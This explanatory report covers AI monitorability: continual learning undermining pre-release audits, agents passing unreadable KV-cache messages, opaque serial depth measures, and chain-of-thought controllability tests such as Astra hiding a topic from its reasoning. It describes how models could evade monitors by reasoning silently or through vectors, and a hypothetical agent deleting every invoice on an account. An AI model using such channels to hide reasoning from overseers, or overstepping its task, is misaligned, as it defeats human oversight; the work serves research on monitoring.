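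Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains the commercial appeal of models that learn during deployment with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. If its weights are fixed, a CodeBot trained in January has no information about software libraries released in March. It also repeats the same mistake in a company's code after a hundred corrections. If its weights changed whenever users accepted or rejected its suggestions, it could learn to use the new libraries and avoid the mistake. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old skills. New learning could also overwrite the model's safety training, which is stored in the same weights.

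This undermines the pre-release audit. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system's behaviour as a probability distribution p(output | z, x), where x is the user's request and z is everything the system carries over from its past, including its weights. In a frozen system z never changes, so a test result stays valid until the next release. In a learning system z changes with experience, and two copies with different users diverge. Without anyone attacking it or deciding to change its rules, CodeBot might learn that users who push back after a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, and gradually refuse less.

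Ordinary training already produces side effects of this kind. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which a model began to mention goblins more often after developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality. That change was harmless and easy to notice, but a change in how the model treats rare, dangerous requests could go unnoticed for months.

Auditors could in principle test the system after every update, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when updates are frequent and differ between users. A service with a million personal copies, each updated nightly, would produce 30 million versions a month. The model might also learn from the tests and become better at passing them. Developers tune monitors on the released version, so after updates the monitors may raise false alarms about behaviour that has become normal, or miss new kinds of failure.

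Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing whole histories of a system instead of single versions. Before release, evaluators would run the system through many simulated sequences of experience to see how it could change. After release, monitors would forecast how each copy will change. The proposal is sensible, but they acknowledge that prediction may face fundamental obstacles, as it does in other dynamical systems, where small differences can grow. Evaluators would also struggle to simulate months of connected events at a real workplace.

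After an incident, the cause becomes harder to find because the harmful behaviour may come from the original training, from later learning, or from a combination of the two. Even when developers find the cause, they may not be able to fix it. Oxford AIGI points out that a developer can delete a harmful document from a text memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. In the same article, published in January 2026, it judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the leading models and was probably some way off.

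### Agents that share a cache

Latent communication between agents needs no new kind of model, because every transformer already produces vectors that another copy can use. Attention works much like the vector memory above. In each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token, and it uses queries from later tokens to draw on them. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software computes them once and stores them in the key-value (KV) cache.

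The key-value cache is very large. In a model with 36 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token, the cache holds 36 × 16 × 128 = 73,728 numbers for one token. At 16 bits each, they take up about 147 kilobytes, compared with 17 bits for the token itself. Most of the cache is redundant, since the software computed all of it from the text. But the entries for one sentence also depend on all the text before it, so they can contain information that isn't in the sentence.

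When two agents run on the same model, the software can copy one agent's cache to the other. The second agent then continues as if it had read the first one's text, without spending time reading it. Copying is harder between different models because their caches have different shapes and the models use the numbers in them differently.

*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a trained "fuser" that combines one model's cache with another's. It first matches up the tokens, because the two models may split the same text differently. It then pairs the layers, starting from the last and working backwards until the shallower model has no layers left. One part of the fuser combines the two caches, a second adjusts the strength of each piece of information, and a gate in each layer controls whether the result is added. The fuser adds to the receiver's cache without overwriting it. A log of the gates would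 let an overseer see which layers had received outside information, but not what that information was.

CacheFuse, the method in *Think Before You Speak* (2026), needs no training. It takes a weighted average of the sending and receiving models' caches, which works only if their dimensions match. In tests on pairs of Qwen3 models of different sizes, it improved the receiving model's performance whether the larger or the smaller model was sending, and sometimes the result was better than either model achieved alone. It also substantially shortened the wait for the first token compared with sending text.

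Other researchers want to remove text from the whole process. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), from Princeton, Stanford and the University of Illinois, combines latent reasoning within each agent with latent messages between agents. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) deals with communication between two different models and cites at least five other methods for passing caches or activations. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, reports theoretical analyses in which latent communication is strictly more expressive than text and less complex.

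These incentives are real, particularly the time saved, because a company that runs thousands of agents pays for every token they read. The evidence that vectors lead to better answers is weaker. A theoretical result about how much a channel can carry doesn't show how much trained models send through it, and CacheFuse's results come from a single model family.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) provides a test of whether a latent message informs the agent that receives it. The test replaces the sender's message with another, such as one from a different problem, and keeps everything else the same, including the receiver's instructions and weights. If the receiver's answer doesn't depend on which message it gets, the message did not inform it, even if the receiver scored better with a message than without one. The same test works for hidden states and KV caches.

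### A billing error, in text and in vectors

Suppose a company runs two agents on the same model. Agent A investigates why some customers received two invoices. Agent B, which can change the billing database, will fix the problem.

In the text version, A reads 2,000 tokens of records and writes to B that a retry after a timeout creates a second invoice. It tells B to delete the later invoice in each pair and adds that it checked this on account 4417. The next morning, the company discovers that B has deleted every invoice on account 4417. An investigator reads the message and sees that A mentioned the account only as an example, so the mistake was B's. If A had written "clear account 4417", the mistake would have been A's, and a monitor reading the messages could have stopped it before B acted.

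In the cache version, A reads the same records but writes no message. The software copies A's cache, about 295 megabytes for 2,000 tokens, to B, which then deletes the same invoices. The log contains the sender, receiver, time and size of the transfer. The investigator can still read the records that A read, and B may have written some of its own reasoning. But nothing readable shows whether A treated account 4417 as an example or as a target.

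The investigator could rerun B with a cache from an unrelated billing case. If B still deletes the invoices, A's cache probably wasn't the cause. If B doesn't delete them, A's cache mattered, but the investigator still doesn't know what in it caused the deletions. With ten agents there are 90 possible sender-receiver pairs, and each agent may pass on a mixture of what it received from several others. Investigators would have little chance of working out what each agent sent to the others.

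### Partial remedies

The most obvious safeguard is to require a written summary with every latent memory or message. But the receiving agent acts on the vectors, so it can work just as well when the summary is incomplete. A developer can test for this by giving the receiver only the summary. If it does much worse, the vectors contained something useful that the summary left out. Equal performance would be reassuring for ordinary work, but the vectors could still contain a hidden message that the task didn't require. Making the receiver always rely on the summary alone would prevent this, but the agents would then be communicating in text again and would lose the efficiency that made vectors attractive.

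Developers can save snapshots of weights that change. An auditor can test a snapshot like any other model, and an investigator can rerun the version that took a particular action, but a snapshot doesn't explain what the model learned. One copy of an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes, so saving a million personal copies every night would take 16 petabytes a night. Storing only the changes could take far less space.

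Oxford AIGI therefore suggests keeping detailed logs of what a system learned, so that investigators could trace a change in behaviour to the experience behind it. The logs would contain users' code and conversations, which would create a privacy problem. The article also suggests separating the parts of a system that learn from those that hold its safety behaviour, and limiting how far a system may drift before someone tests it again. None of these ideas is fully developed. A drift limit depends on measuring the right thing, and Pacchiardi and colleagues note that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

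Outsiders first need to know which systems use these channels. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to disclose whether their agents communicate or store shared memories as latent vectors, or receive parts of each other's KV cache. The proposal covers internal prototypes as well as released models. The question about caches needs careful wording because software can also reuse a cache to avoid processing the same text twice. This is harmless if the text is in the receiving agent's prompt, where a monitor can read it.

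### The cost of returning to text

Shared caches are the easiest of these designs to abandon. A developer who added them to finished models, as with CacheFuse, can return to text by changing a setting, though the agents will run more slowly. Agents trained to work together through vectors may have become poor at explaining themselves to one another in text, and the developer would have to repeat some post-training.

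A developer can also disconnect a vector memory by changing a setting if the model can work without it, but the agent then loses everything stored there. The developer could first ask the agent to write out its memories as text, though nobody could confirm that the text was complete. A model that has relied on such a memory since pretraining might need to be pretrained again.

A developer who kept the audited checkpoint can reload it and undo all later weight changes at once. Without it, the developer has to retrain from an earlier version that survives. Either way, the system loses what it learned in use, and this loss grows with time. Resetting CodeBot after a week would lose very little, but resetting it after a year would erase a year's knowledge of a company's code, giving the company a strong reason to keep the unaudited version.

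None of these steps recovers messages the agents have already exchanged. Recomputing a cache, like recomputing latent reasoning, requires the agent's complete inputs and exact weights, so a message is permanently lost if the weights have changed and nobody saved the old ones.

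## Opaque serial depth, a measure that can be taken before training

A developer choosing among these architectures needs to estimate how much hidden reasoning each could do. The number of layers is an imprecise measure because "layer" has no fixed meaning. Attention involves a longer sequence of operations than a simple multiplication, and engineers could reasonably count the small rescaling steps between operations as layers or leave them out. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah propose a stricter measure, opaque serial depth, which they define as the length of the longest computation a system can perform without passing through a step people can read.

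### Circuit depth

The unit comes from complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems require. A circuit breaks a calculation into small operations called gates. Wires carry numbers from one gate to the next and never loop back. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

For example, a circuit can sum eight numbers by adding them in four pairs, adding the four results in two pairs, and then adding the last two. That takes seven additions, but no path passes through more than three of them, so the depth is 3. In general, a sum of n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Depth corresponds to the time a calculation would take with unlimited processors working in parallel.

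Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow gates that combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, and gates that apply a function made of smooth pieces to a single number. Each gate adds 1 to the length of a path. Many circuits can perform the same calculation, so the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of [ max over paths P in C of length(P) ]

Here f is the function the neural network computes. The minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the network's number of weights. Without this limit, a circuit could store the output for every input in a huge table and look it up in relatively few steps. The definition depends on what the network computes, not on how engineers describe it, so a developer can't lower the depth by relabelling layers.

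Complexity theory also gives a reason to expect that low depth restricts hidden planning. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently have no low-depth circuits, including planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. A shallow network should therefore be able to do little planning in a single pass. But these theorems concern problems whose size grows without limit, so nobody can use them to calculate how much planning fits into a few thousand steps.

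### Interpretable bottlenecks

Producing a whole answer takes many passes through the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat all of them as one large circuit, in which the outputs of each pass feed into later ones, and then mark the points people can read. Such a point is an interpretable bottleneck if information has to pass through it in readable form. The opaque serial depth is

max over readable points u of Depth(fᵤ)

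where fᵤ is the function that computes u from the nearest earlier readable points. When a standard transformer writes 10,000 tokens, the count starts again at each token. Its opaque serial depth is therefore the depth of a single pass, measured at the last token, where attention has the most text to add up.

The measured depth depends heavily on which points in the computation count as readable, and "readable" has no precise definition. One approach is to test whether a reader can answer questions about the computation from the point alone. For example, evaluators might give the model a problem with or without a hint and check whether the reader can tell which version the model received. A harder test is to search for questions that the reader gets wrong even though the point must contain the answer.

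The other approach looks at how training shaped the point. People can probably read it if training pushed it to imitate human writing or to look good to human judges, and pushed only weakly towards anything else. By this standard, a lightly trained model's chain of thought is more likely to be readable than that of a model with extensive reinforcement learning, and vectors trained only to be useful for solving problems are the least likely to be readable.

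When a model's training leaves doubt about whether it relies on the ordinary meaning of its written reasoning, developers can replace that reasoning with a paraphrase and test whether the model still solves the task. If performance drops, the model may have relied on something else in the text. Unfamiliar phrasing may also cause a drop, so researchers first fine-tune the model lightly on both the original and the paraphrased reasoning.

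Opaque serial depth does not measure how much a readable point, which is only a snapshot of the computation, reveals about a model's reasoning. If a diffusion model's draft contains "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next, an overseer can see that the guess changed but not why. A chain of thought usually reveals more, because models learned from people to write out their reasoning.

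### From a toy network to Gemma 3

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound. The search procedure starts at each readable point and works backwards through everything that point depends on:

depth(v) = cost(v) + max over inputs w of depth(w)

Here v is an operation, and each w is something v takes as input. v adds 1 to the total if it is a simple operation on one or two numbers, log₂ n (rounded up) if it sums n numbers, and 0 if it only rearranges data. The search stops whenever it reaches another readable point, which adds 0. The largest total is the upper bound.

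Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight (1), apply the ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply by weights (1), add four products (2), apply the ReLU (1) | 4 |
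| Output | Multiply by weights (1), add four products (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

The network performs 47 operations in total, but no chain is longer than 9. Widening both hidden layers to eight neurons would raise the depth only to 11, because each of the two sums would need one more level. Adding another hidden layer of four neurons instead would raise it to 13.

The same method works on real language models. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four cover the whole text and have a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Turning the first token into a vector and the last vector into a prediction adds 48. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15, so the total is

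22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

| Model | Layers | Upper bound at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the text length has even less effect, adding just 8 to the bound for the 1B model.

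Such a calculation can take several hours by hand, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that runs the search on a model's code in a few seconds. The program needs only the model's design, not its trained weights. Its bounds for Gemma 3 were 27 to 29% higher than the manual ones because it misses some simplifications.

The program's bounds can also be misleading. It gave a bound of only 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that such models are probably shallower than dense ones, which use all their weights for every token. But the bound for their example was based on 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while the dense model they compared it with had 48 layers and a far longer text.

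When Engels and colleagues ran the same program on Gemma 4, it measured a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a larger dense model. The program had counted a sorting step that groups tokens by subnetwork only for efficiency and does not add to the true depth. Its raw numbers are therefore safest for comparing models with similar code.

### Growth by architecture

Developers can also work out how depth would grow if they scaled up a design. In the formulas below, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens in the text, D is the length of the model's vectors, and R is the number of latent reasoning steps. O(…) gives the rate of growth, ignoring constant factors.

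| Design | Opaque serial depth | Longest unreadable path |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) | Once through the layers |
| Recurrent blocks instead of attention | O((L + T) log D) | Up through the layers and along the text |
| Continuous latent reasoning | O(L × R × (log T + log D)) | Through the layers once for every reasoning step |
| Persistent opaque memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D | Through every earlier use that contributed to the memory |

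In the standard transformer, each layer sums numbers across its vectors, which takes a depth of log D, and across the text, which takes log T. Recurrent blocks pass a hidden state from each token to the next. A path can move up through at most L layers and sideways across at most T tokens, so the depth grows linearly with the length of the text. For latent reasoning, the formula assumes that nobody can read the vectors. If Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 latent reasoning steps, the bound on its depth would rise from 11,662 to nearly 12 million.

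Opaque memory has no such limit, because a hidden chain of reasoning can continue through it indefinitely. Developers could calculate a bound from the total number of times the model has run, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that bound to be too high to offer any assurance.

Some designs have less opaque serial depth than the way they run suggests, because the definition uses the shallowest equivalent circuit. Mamba, a well-known alternative to attention, usually passes a hidden state along the text one token at a time, but a mathematically equivalent calculation handles all the tokens in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore find that Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

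A looped transformer that repeats its whole stack k times has about k times the depth of one pass, as long as each loop draws only on information from the same or earlier loops at previous tokens. Huginn's developers also proposed a variant in which different loops share stored keys and values. An early loop can then use the result of a late loop at the previous token, so the hidden calculation can continue from one token to the next. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the depth of this variant grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so limiting the loops per token would not cap it.

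### DiffusionGemma's two depths

For DiffusionGemma, the choice of which points to treat as readable changes the measured depth by a factor of about 26. The model revises a block of tokens in up to 48 steps. If the vectors it passes between steps are unreadable, the longest path runs through every step, and the depth is asymptotically about 48 times that of a standard model. The program's bound in that case is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the bound for the comparable Gemma 4 model.

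If people can read what passes between steps, the path covers only one step and the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The ratio of 28.6 is well below 48 because much of the one-step figure is not repeated in later steps. The two bounds imply that each extra step adds only about 12,400. DiffusionGemma also usually stops well before step 48, so even on the pessimistic assumption its typical depth is about a third of the maximum.

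The evidence described earlier favours the lower figure, since reducing the vectors to a few likely tokens did not hurt performance. But Engels and colleagues write that their argument "is not airtight", because the label "interpretable" could hide deceptive reasoning. A developer could make the lower figure more secure by reducing the vectors in the same way whenever the model runs. Otherwise, the figure depends on how the model used its vectors in the tests, and further training could change that.

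### Redwood's version, NLS depth

A measure that requires tests on the finished model is of little use to a developer before training. In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues proposed a variant that classifies points in the computation by their origin rather than by whether people can read them. They call it NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A natural-language-rooted node is a point that meets the conditions below.

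| Condition | What fails it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at this point | Ordinary activations inside a layer |
| The point can output only what it learned to output in pretraining, apart from a few markers with defined meanings | Invented reasoning tokens; blends of several tokens |
| Developers have not changed the model to treat the output as another kind of data | Text that serves as a code for activations |
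| No gradients pass back through the point during training | Coconut's reasoning vectors |

The material can be prose, code, images, audio or text from another model, even if that model's reasoning is hard to follow. Sheffield and colleagues think the condition on gradients follows from the others, but they list it separately because of the risk, described earlier, that gradients make vectors unreadable.

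The condition on kinds of data closes a loophole involving natural language autoencoders, which researchers can train to turn a model's activations into text and then reconstruct the activations from that text. A developer could insert one between the steps of a latent-reasoning model and cite the text as proof that the model's reasoning is readable. But with enough text for a near-perfect reconstruction, the system would behave just like one that passed the vectors directly. The text would be a code for the vectors, and its ordinary meaning might be irrelevant.

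The architecture, the training recipe and the planned settings for use determine whether a point meets these conditions, and a developer knows all of them before training. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring that the finished model's reasoning be legible or survive paraphrasing, but nobody could check either in advance. A legibility rule would also give developers an incentive to train the reasoning to read like clean English, which could make it a less faithful account of the model's thinking.

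In the revised definition, a gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and the circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. The circuit may differ from the model in details such as rounding, but a shallower model that merely matches the original's test scores does not qualify.

These rules allow several shortcuts, such as packing two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit value or using a single gate to carry out several simple operations. The shortcuts lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, although the model is the same. Depths can be compared only if they are calculated by the same method, so Redwood Research suggests expressing a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

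For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed result.

The measure can cover a whole AI system as well as a single model. An agent that keeps text notes, summarises its own history in text and writes messages to other agents has the same NLS depth as one pass through its model. If it keeps its notes as vectors, the longest chain of unread memories determines the depth.

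No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any secret model had more than twice that. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If this continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Running every layer twice would double depth immediately.

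Two Chinese models have unusually high opaque serial depth for their number of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small normalisation calculation many times, which adds 12,200 to its depth over 61 layers. Each calculation involves only 16 numbers and no learned weights, so it can't contain hidden planning, and Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3's extra depth comes from a form of recurrence that learns what information to carry forward through the text. They consider this somewhat more worrying, but probably less dangerous than the same depth from stacked layers.

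NLS depth differs most from Google DeepMind's approach in how it treats DiffusionGemma. The model's vectors blend many tokens, so they fail the conditions and the model counts as deep, however well researchers can decode it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would accept such blends as readable if they are still based on ordinary tokens and training has not changed. The stricter rule is better for planning because a developer can't count on a future decoder to work, but it may discourage designs that would have remained readable in practice.

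### What a low depth leaves open

A model can have a low NLS depth and still be hard to monitor. If reinforcement learning turns its reasoning into private shorthand, every token still counts as rooted in natural language, so the depth does not change. OpenAI found in November 2026 that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their reasoning reveals, and neither change would increase the measured depth.

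Opaque serial depth also excludes ordinary weight updates between sessions, because Sheffield and colleagues treat them as training by the company, not as part of the system's own reasoning. A coding assistant could therefore change considerably as it learns from users while its reported depth stays the same.

Depth also counts only work done in sequence. A thousand agents could examine a thousand plans at once without increasing it. Redwood Research notes that if the agents then exchanged parts of their key-value caches, depth might rise only slightly, even though the hidden communication could be dangerous. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation that a group of models can perform without exchanging readable tokens. That figure grows much faster than depth as ordinary models get larger, so it is mainly useful for detecting the very large jump that occurs when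 developers connect many agents through vectors.

An upper bound also does not show how much of the available depth a model uses. Much of a long path may go to routine arithmetic that contributes little to reasoning. Training can also teach a model to do in a single pass several steps it once wrote out. This does not change the depth, because the capacity was already there. Detecting such a shift requires testing what the finished model can do without writing out the steps.

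It is also unclear how low the depth needs to be. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, cites researcher Fabien Roger's earlier proposal to count a system as reasoning mainly in text if no unreadable path exceeds 100,000 operations. By Roger's count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so the model could loop 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, considers such limits far too generous. After consulting experts on circuit complexity, Irving reported that a bound on depth provides real protection only if it is very low.

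Estimates of how much extra depth matters are rough. The post cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could complete without written reasoning, measured by how long the task takes a person. If that held, a model with twice as many layers could complete tasks about six times as long. But the experiments had several confounding factors, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The post also cites a back-of-the-envelope estimate that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors would take six to eight times as many layers.

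The measure is therefore much better at identifying large architectural changes than at ranking similar models. Replacing text with 1,000 latent steps multiplies depth about a thousandfold, far more than resolving any of the disputes over gates or sorting steps would change it. A twofold change is harder to interpret, and this is a problem for OpenAI's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models released between the two may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors even if OpenAI's statement is true.

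## How pretraining, scale and reinforcement learning reduce the need for written reasoning

Opaque serial depth limits what a model can work out between one written token and the next, and training determines how much of that capacity the model uses. One model may have to write 17 × 24 as 340 + 68, while another with identical layers gives 408 immediately because it learned to do the whole calculation in one pass. A model can therefore come to write down less of the reasoning overseers need, even if its developer never rewards or looks at the reasoning text.

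Monitors benefit from a transformer's need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) points out that monitors also benefit because models struggle to suppress information even when instructed to. Researchers now track the first property by measuring no-CoT capability, which is how hard a task a model can solve without writing any reasoning. They track the second by measuring CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its written reasoning may contain while still solving the task.

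### Measuring what a model can do silently

Evaluators measure no-CoT capability by switching off the written reasoning and asking for an answer. They have to choose tasks carefully, because the model may reason in its final answer or in a tool call instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore includes tasks that require an immediate numerical answer.

UK AISI expresses the result as a time horizon, which is an estimate of how long people need to solve the competition mathematics problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving. In results that OpenAI published with the system card in September 2026, the horizon was 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model OpenAI used for comparison. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was therefore 8.6 times as long, or just over three doublings.

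The institute warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate. If some of the problems or their solutions were in Astra's training data, the model could have recalled answers instead of working them out. OpenAI's own tests with reasoning switched off also showed a large gain in Astra's abilities, so contamination probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

Astra's half-hour horizon in mathematics doesn't mean that it can plan half an hour of sabotage without written reasoning. A competition problem is self-contained and has one correct answer, whereas a harmful project usually requires gathering information over many steps, and monitors can see those actions.

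The measure can also understate the risk, because a model could write out the harmless parts of a long task and do only the incriminating parts silently. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, compares this to plotting a revolution with a notebook that the secret police will read, but which the plotter can still use for harmless notes such as train times. The total task could then be much longer than the model's no-CoT horizon.

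### Measuring control over the reasoning text

The standard test of controllability is CoT-Control, which OpenAI introduced in March 2026 in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a question from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

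All 13 models in the March study did badly, with the leading models scoring between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly. An automated search found prompts that increased controllability, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but added that nobody knew why it was low or whether it would stay low.

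Long reasoning is harder to control than short reasoning. A model with a 99.9% chance of obeying a rule at each token would get through 100 tokens without a mistake about 90% of the time, but through 1,000 tokens only about 37% of the time. Comparisons between models therefore have to use reasoning of similar length.

For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Compliance rose across all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reported. One instruction was to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. The two older models failed, while Astra wrote a short, correct derivation in alternating capitals. Another question asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", with an instruction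 to think about anything else. Astra described a desk, a mug and dust in the sunlight in its reasoning, and then answered correctly.

On UK AISI's version of the test, Astra scored 93% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%. These scores are much higher than OpenAI's for the same models, so a controllability score means little outside the test that produced it. Astra still scored much higher than Sol on both tests. UK AISI found that control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

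CoT-Control measures whether models follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, which is only a proxy for whether they can hide something on purpose. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* explains that real evasion is hard to measure because current models seem to have no reason to attempt it. Even with a reason, a model might fail because it is unreliable or because it honestly reports what it is doing. A model that can write in lowercase might still be unable to omit a plan it needs to work through, or might be able to omit it but have no inclination to do so. A low score is not enough to rule out a problem, because training can make reasoning less informative without the model deliberately controlling it.

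### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

In November 2026, OpenAI used both measures to study how different stages of development affect the reasoning text.

| What the developer changes | Effect OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that gives the base model lower perplexity | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Architecture | Better reasoning without a chain of thought, for some changes |
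| Reinforcement learning | Can increase CoT controllability |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase CoT controllability |

A base model is a model after pretraining and before post-training. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave each actual token based on the ones before it. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity is about 2.8. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers can compare perplexities fairly only on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way.

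Better prediction probably improves silent reasoning because, during pretraining, the model has to predict text that people wrote and can't insert its own intermediate steps. If a textbook prints a problem and then immediately gives the answer, the model can predict the answer well only by calculating it inside its layers or remembering it. People leave out many of their intermediate thoughts when they write, so ordinary text contains many such gaps. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for filling them silently, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

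In the December 2026 forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the model can do without written reasoning after fine-tuning. Perplexity itself may not be the cause, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and deeper. But developers know a base model's perplexity before they start reinforcement learning, so they could still use it to estimate how much silent reasoning to expect. draganover asks all leading developers to publish the relationship between perplexity and silent reasoning for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

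Perplexity doesn't capture everything that makes a model more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity. Their scores on a general capabilities index still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). Much of that progress probably came from post-training.

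This difference could matter for oversight because better post-training may improve what a model does with written reasoning, which monitors can read, while lower perplexity improves what it does silently. According to Ivanov, OpenAI has proposed capping perplexity as a way to pace AI development. Such a cap might also slow the growth of silent reasoning, but Ivanov measured overall capability, not capability without written reasoning, so that effect is untested.

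Architectural changes such as recurrent depth can add to the effect of pretraining.

The other two findings concern control over the text. Model-generated data is training text written by earlier models. It may increase controllability because it contains many examples of reasoning in a particular style, which a new model can learn to imitate or vary. This is only a possible mechanism. An increase in controllability also does not show that a model has begun to hide anything.

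OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The evidence supports this general trend, but it doesn't show how quickly monitors will begin to miss misconduct, because neither measure counts misconduct that a monitor missed.

### Why earlier studies of reinforcement learning found the opposite

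The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict OpenAI's work from March. OpenAI found that larger open-weight models controlled their reasoning somewhat better than smaller ones, but that control fell with further post-training. The clearest case was OLMo-3-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model whose controllability score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

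Another encouraging finding is that monitorability sometimes improves early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, even though the models aren't rewarded for being easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested this across several model families and training domains in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They found that the improvement was not universal and depended strongly on the training data, and that the diversity of that data was critical.

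These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies did not all measure the same thing. Xiong and colleagues measured how faithfully and informatively the text reflects the model's internal computation. A model could get better both at explaining itself by default and at following instructions to write something else.

Longer reasoning may account for part of the fall in OLMo's score. Reinforcement learning often teaches models to reason for longer, which gives them more chances to break a rule. In the example with a 99.9% chance of success per token, lengthening the reasoning from 500 to 3,000 tokens would reduce compliance from 61% to 5%, even if the model's skill stayed the same. Comparing OLMo's scores at equal lengths throughout training would show how much of the fall length explains.

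The training tasks were also very different. Mathematics problems with checkable answers don't reward a model for controlling its style, but leading models now train in much more varied environments. In *An Alien Mind*, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Pachocki (2026) writes that these models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and communication with people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning. A model that learns to adapt its messages to different readers could apply the same skill to its reasoning.

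More capable base models may also have more freedom in what they write. A weak model needs most of its text for intermediate results and can't easily rearrange it to satisfy an arbitrary rule, while a model that can do much of the work without writing it down has more room to adjust its text. Korbak, quoted in the same commentary, said that controllability correlated strongly with no-CoT capability across a few generations of OpenAI models, which fits this idea.

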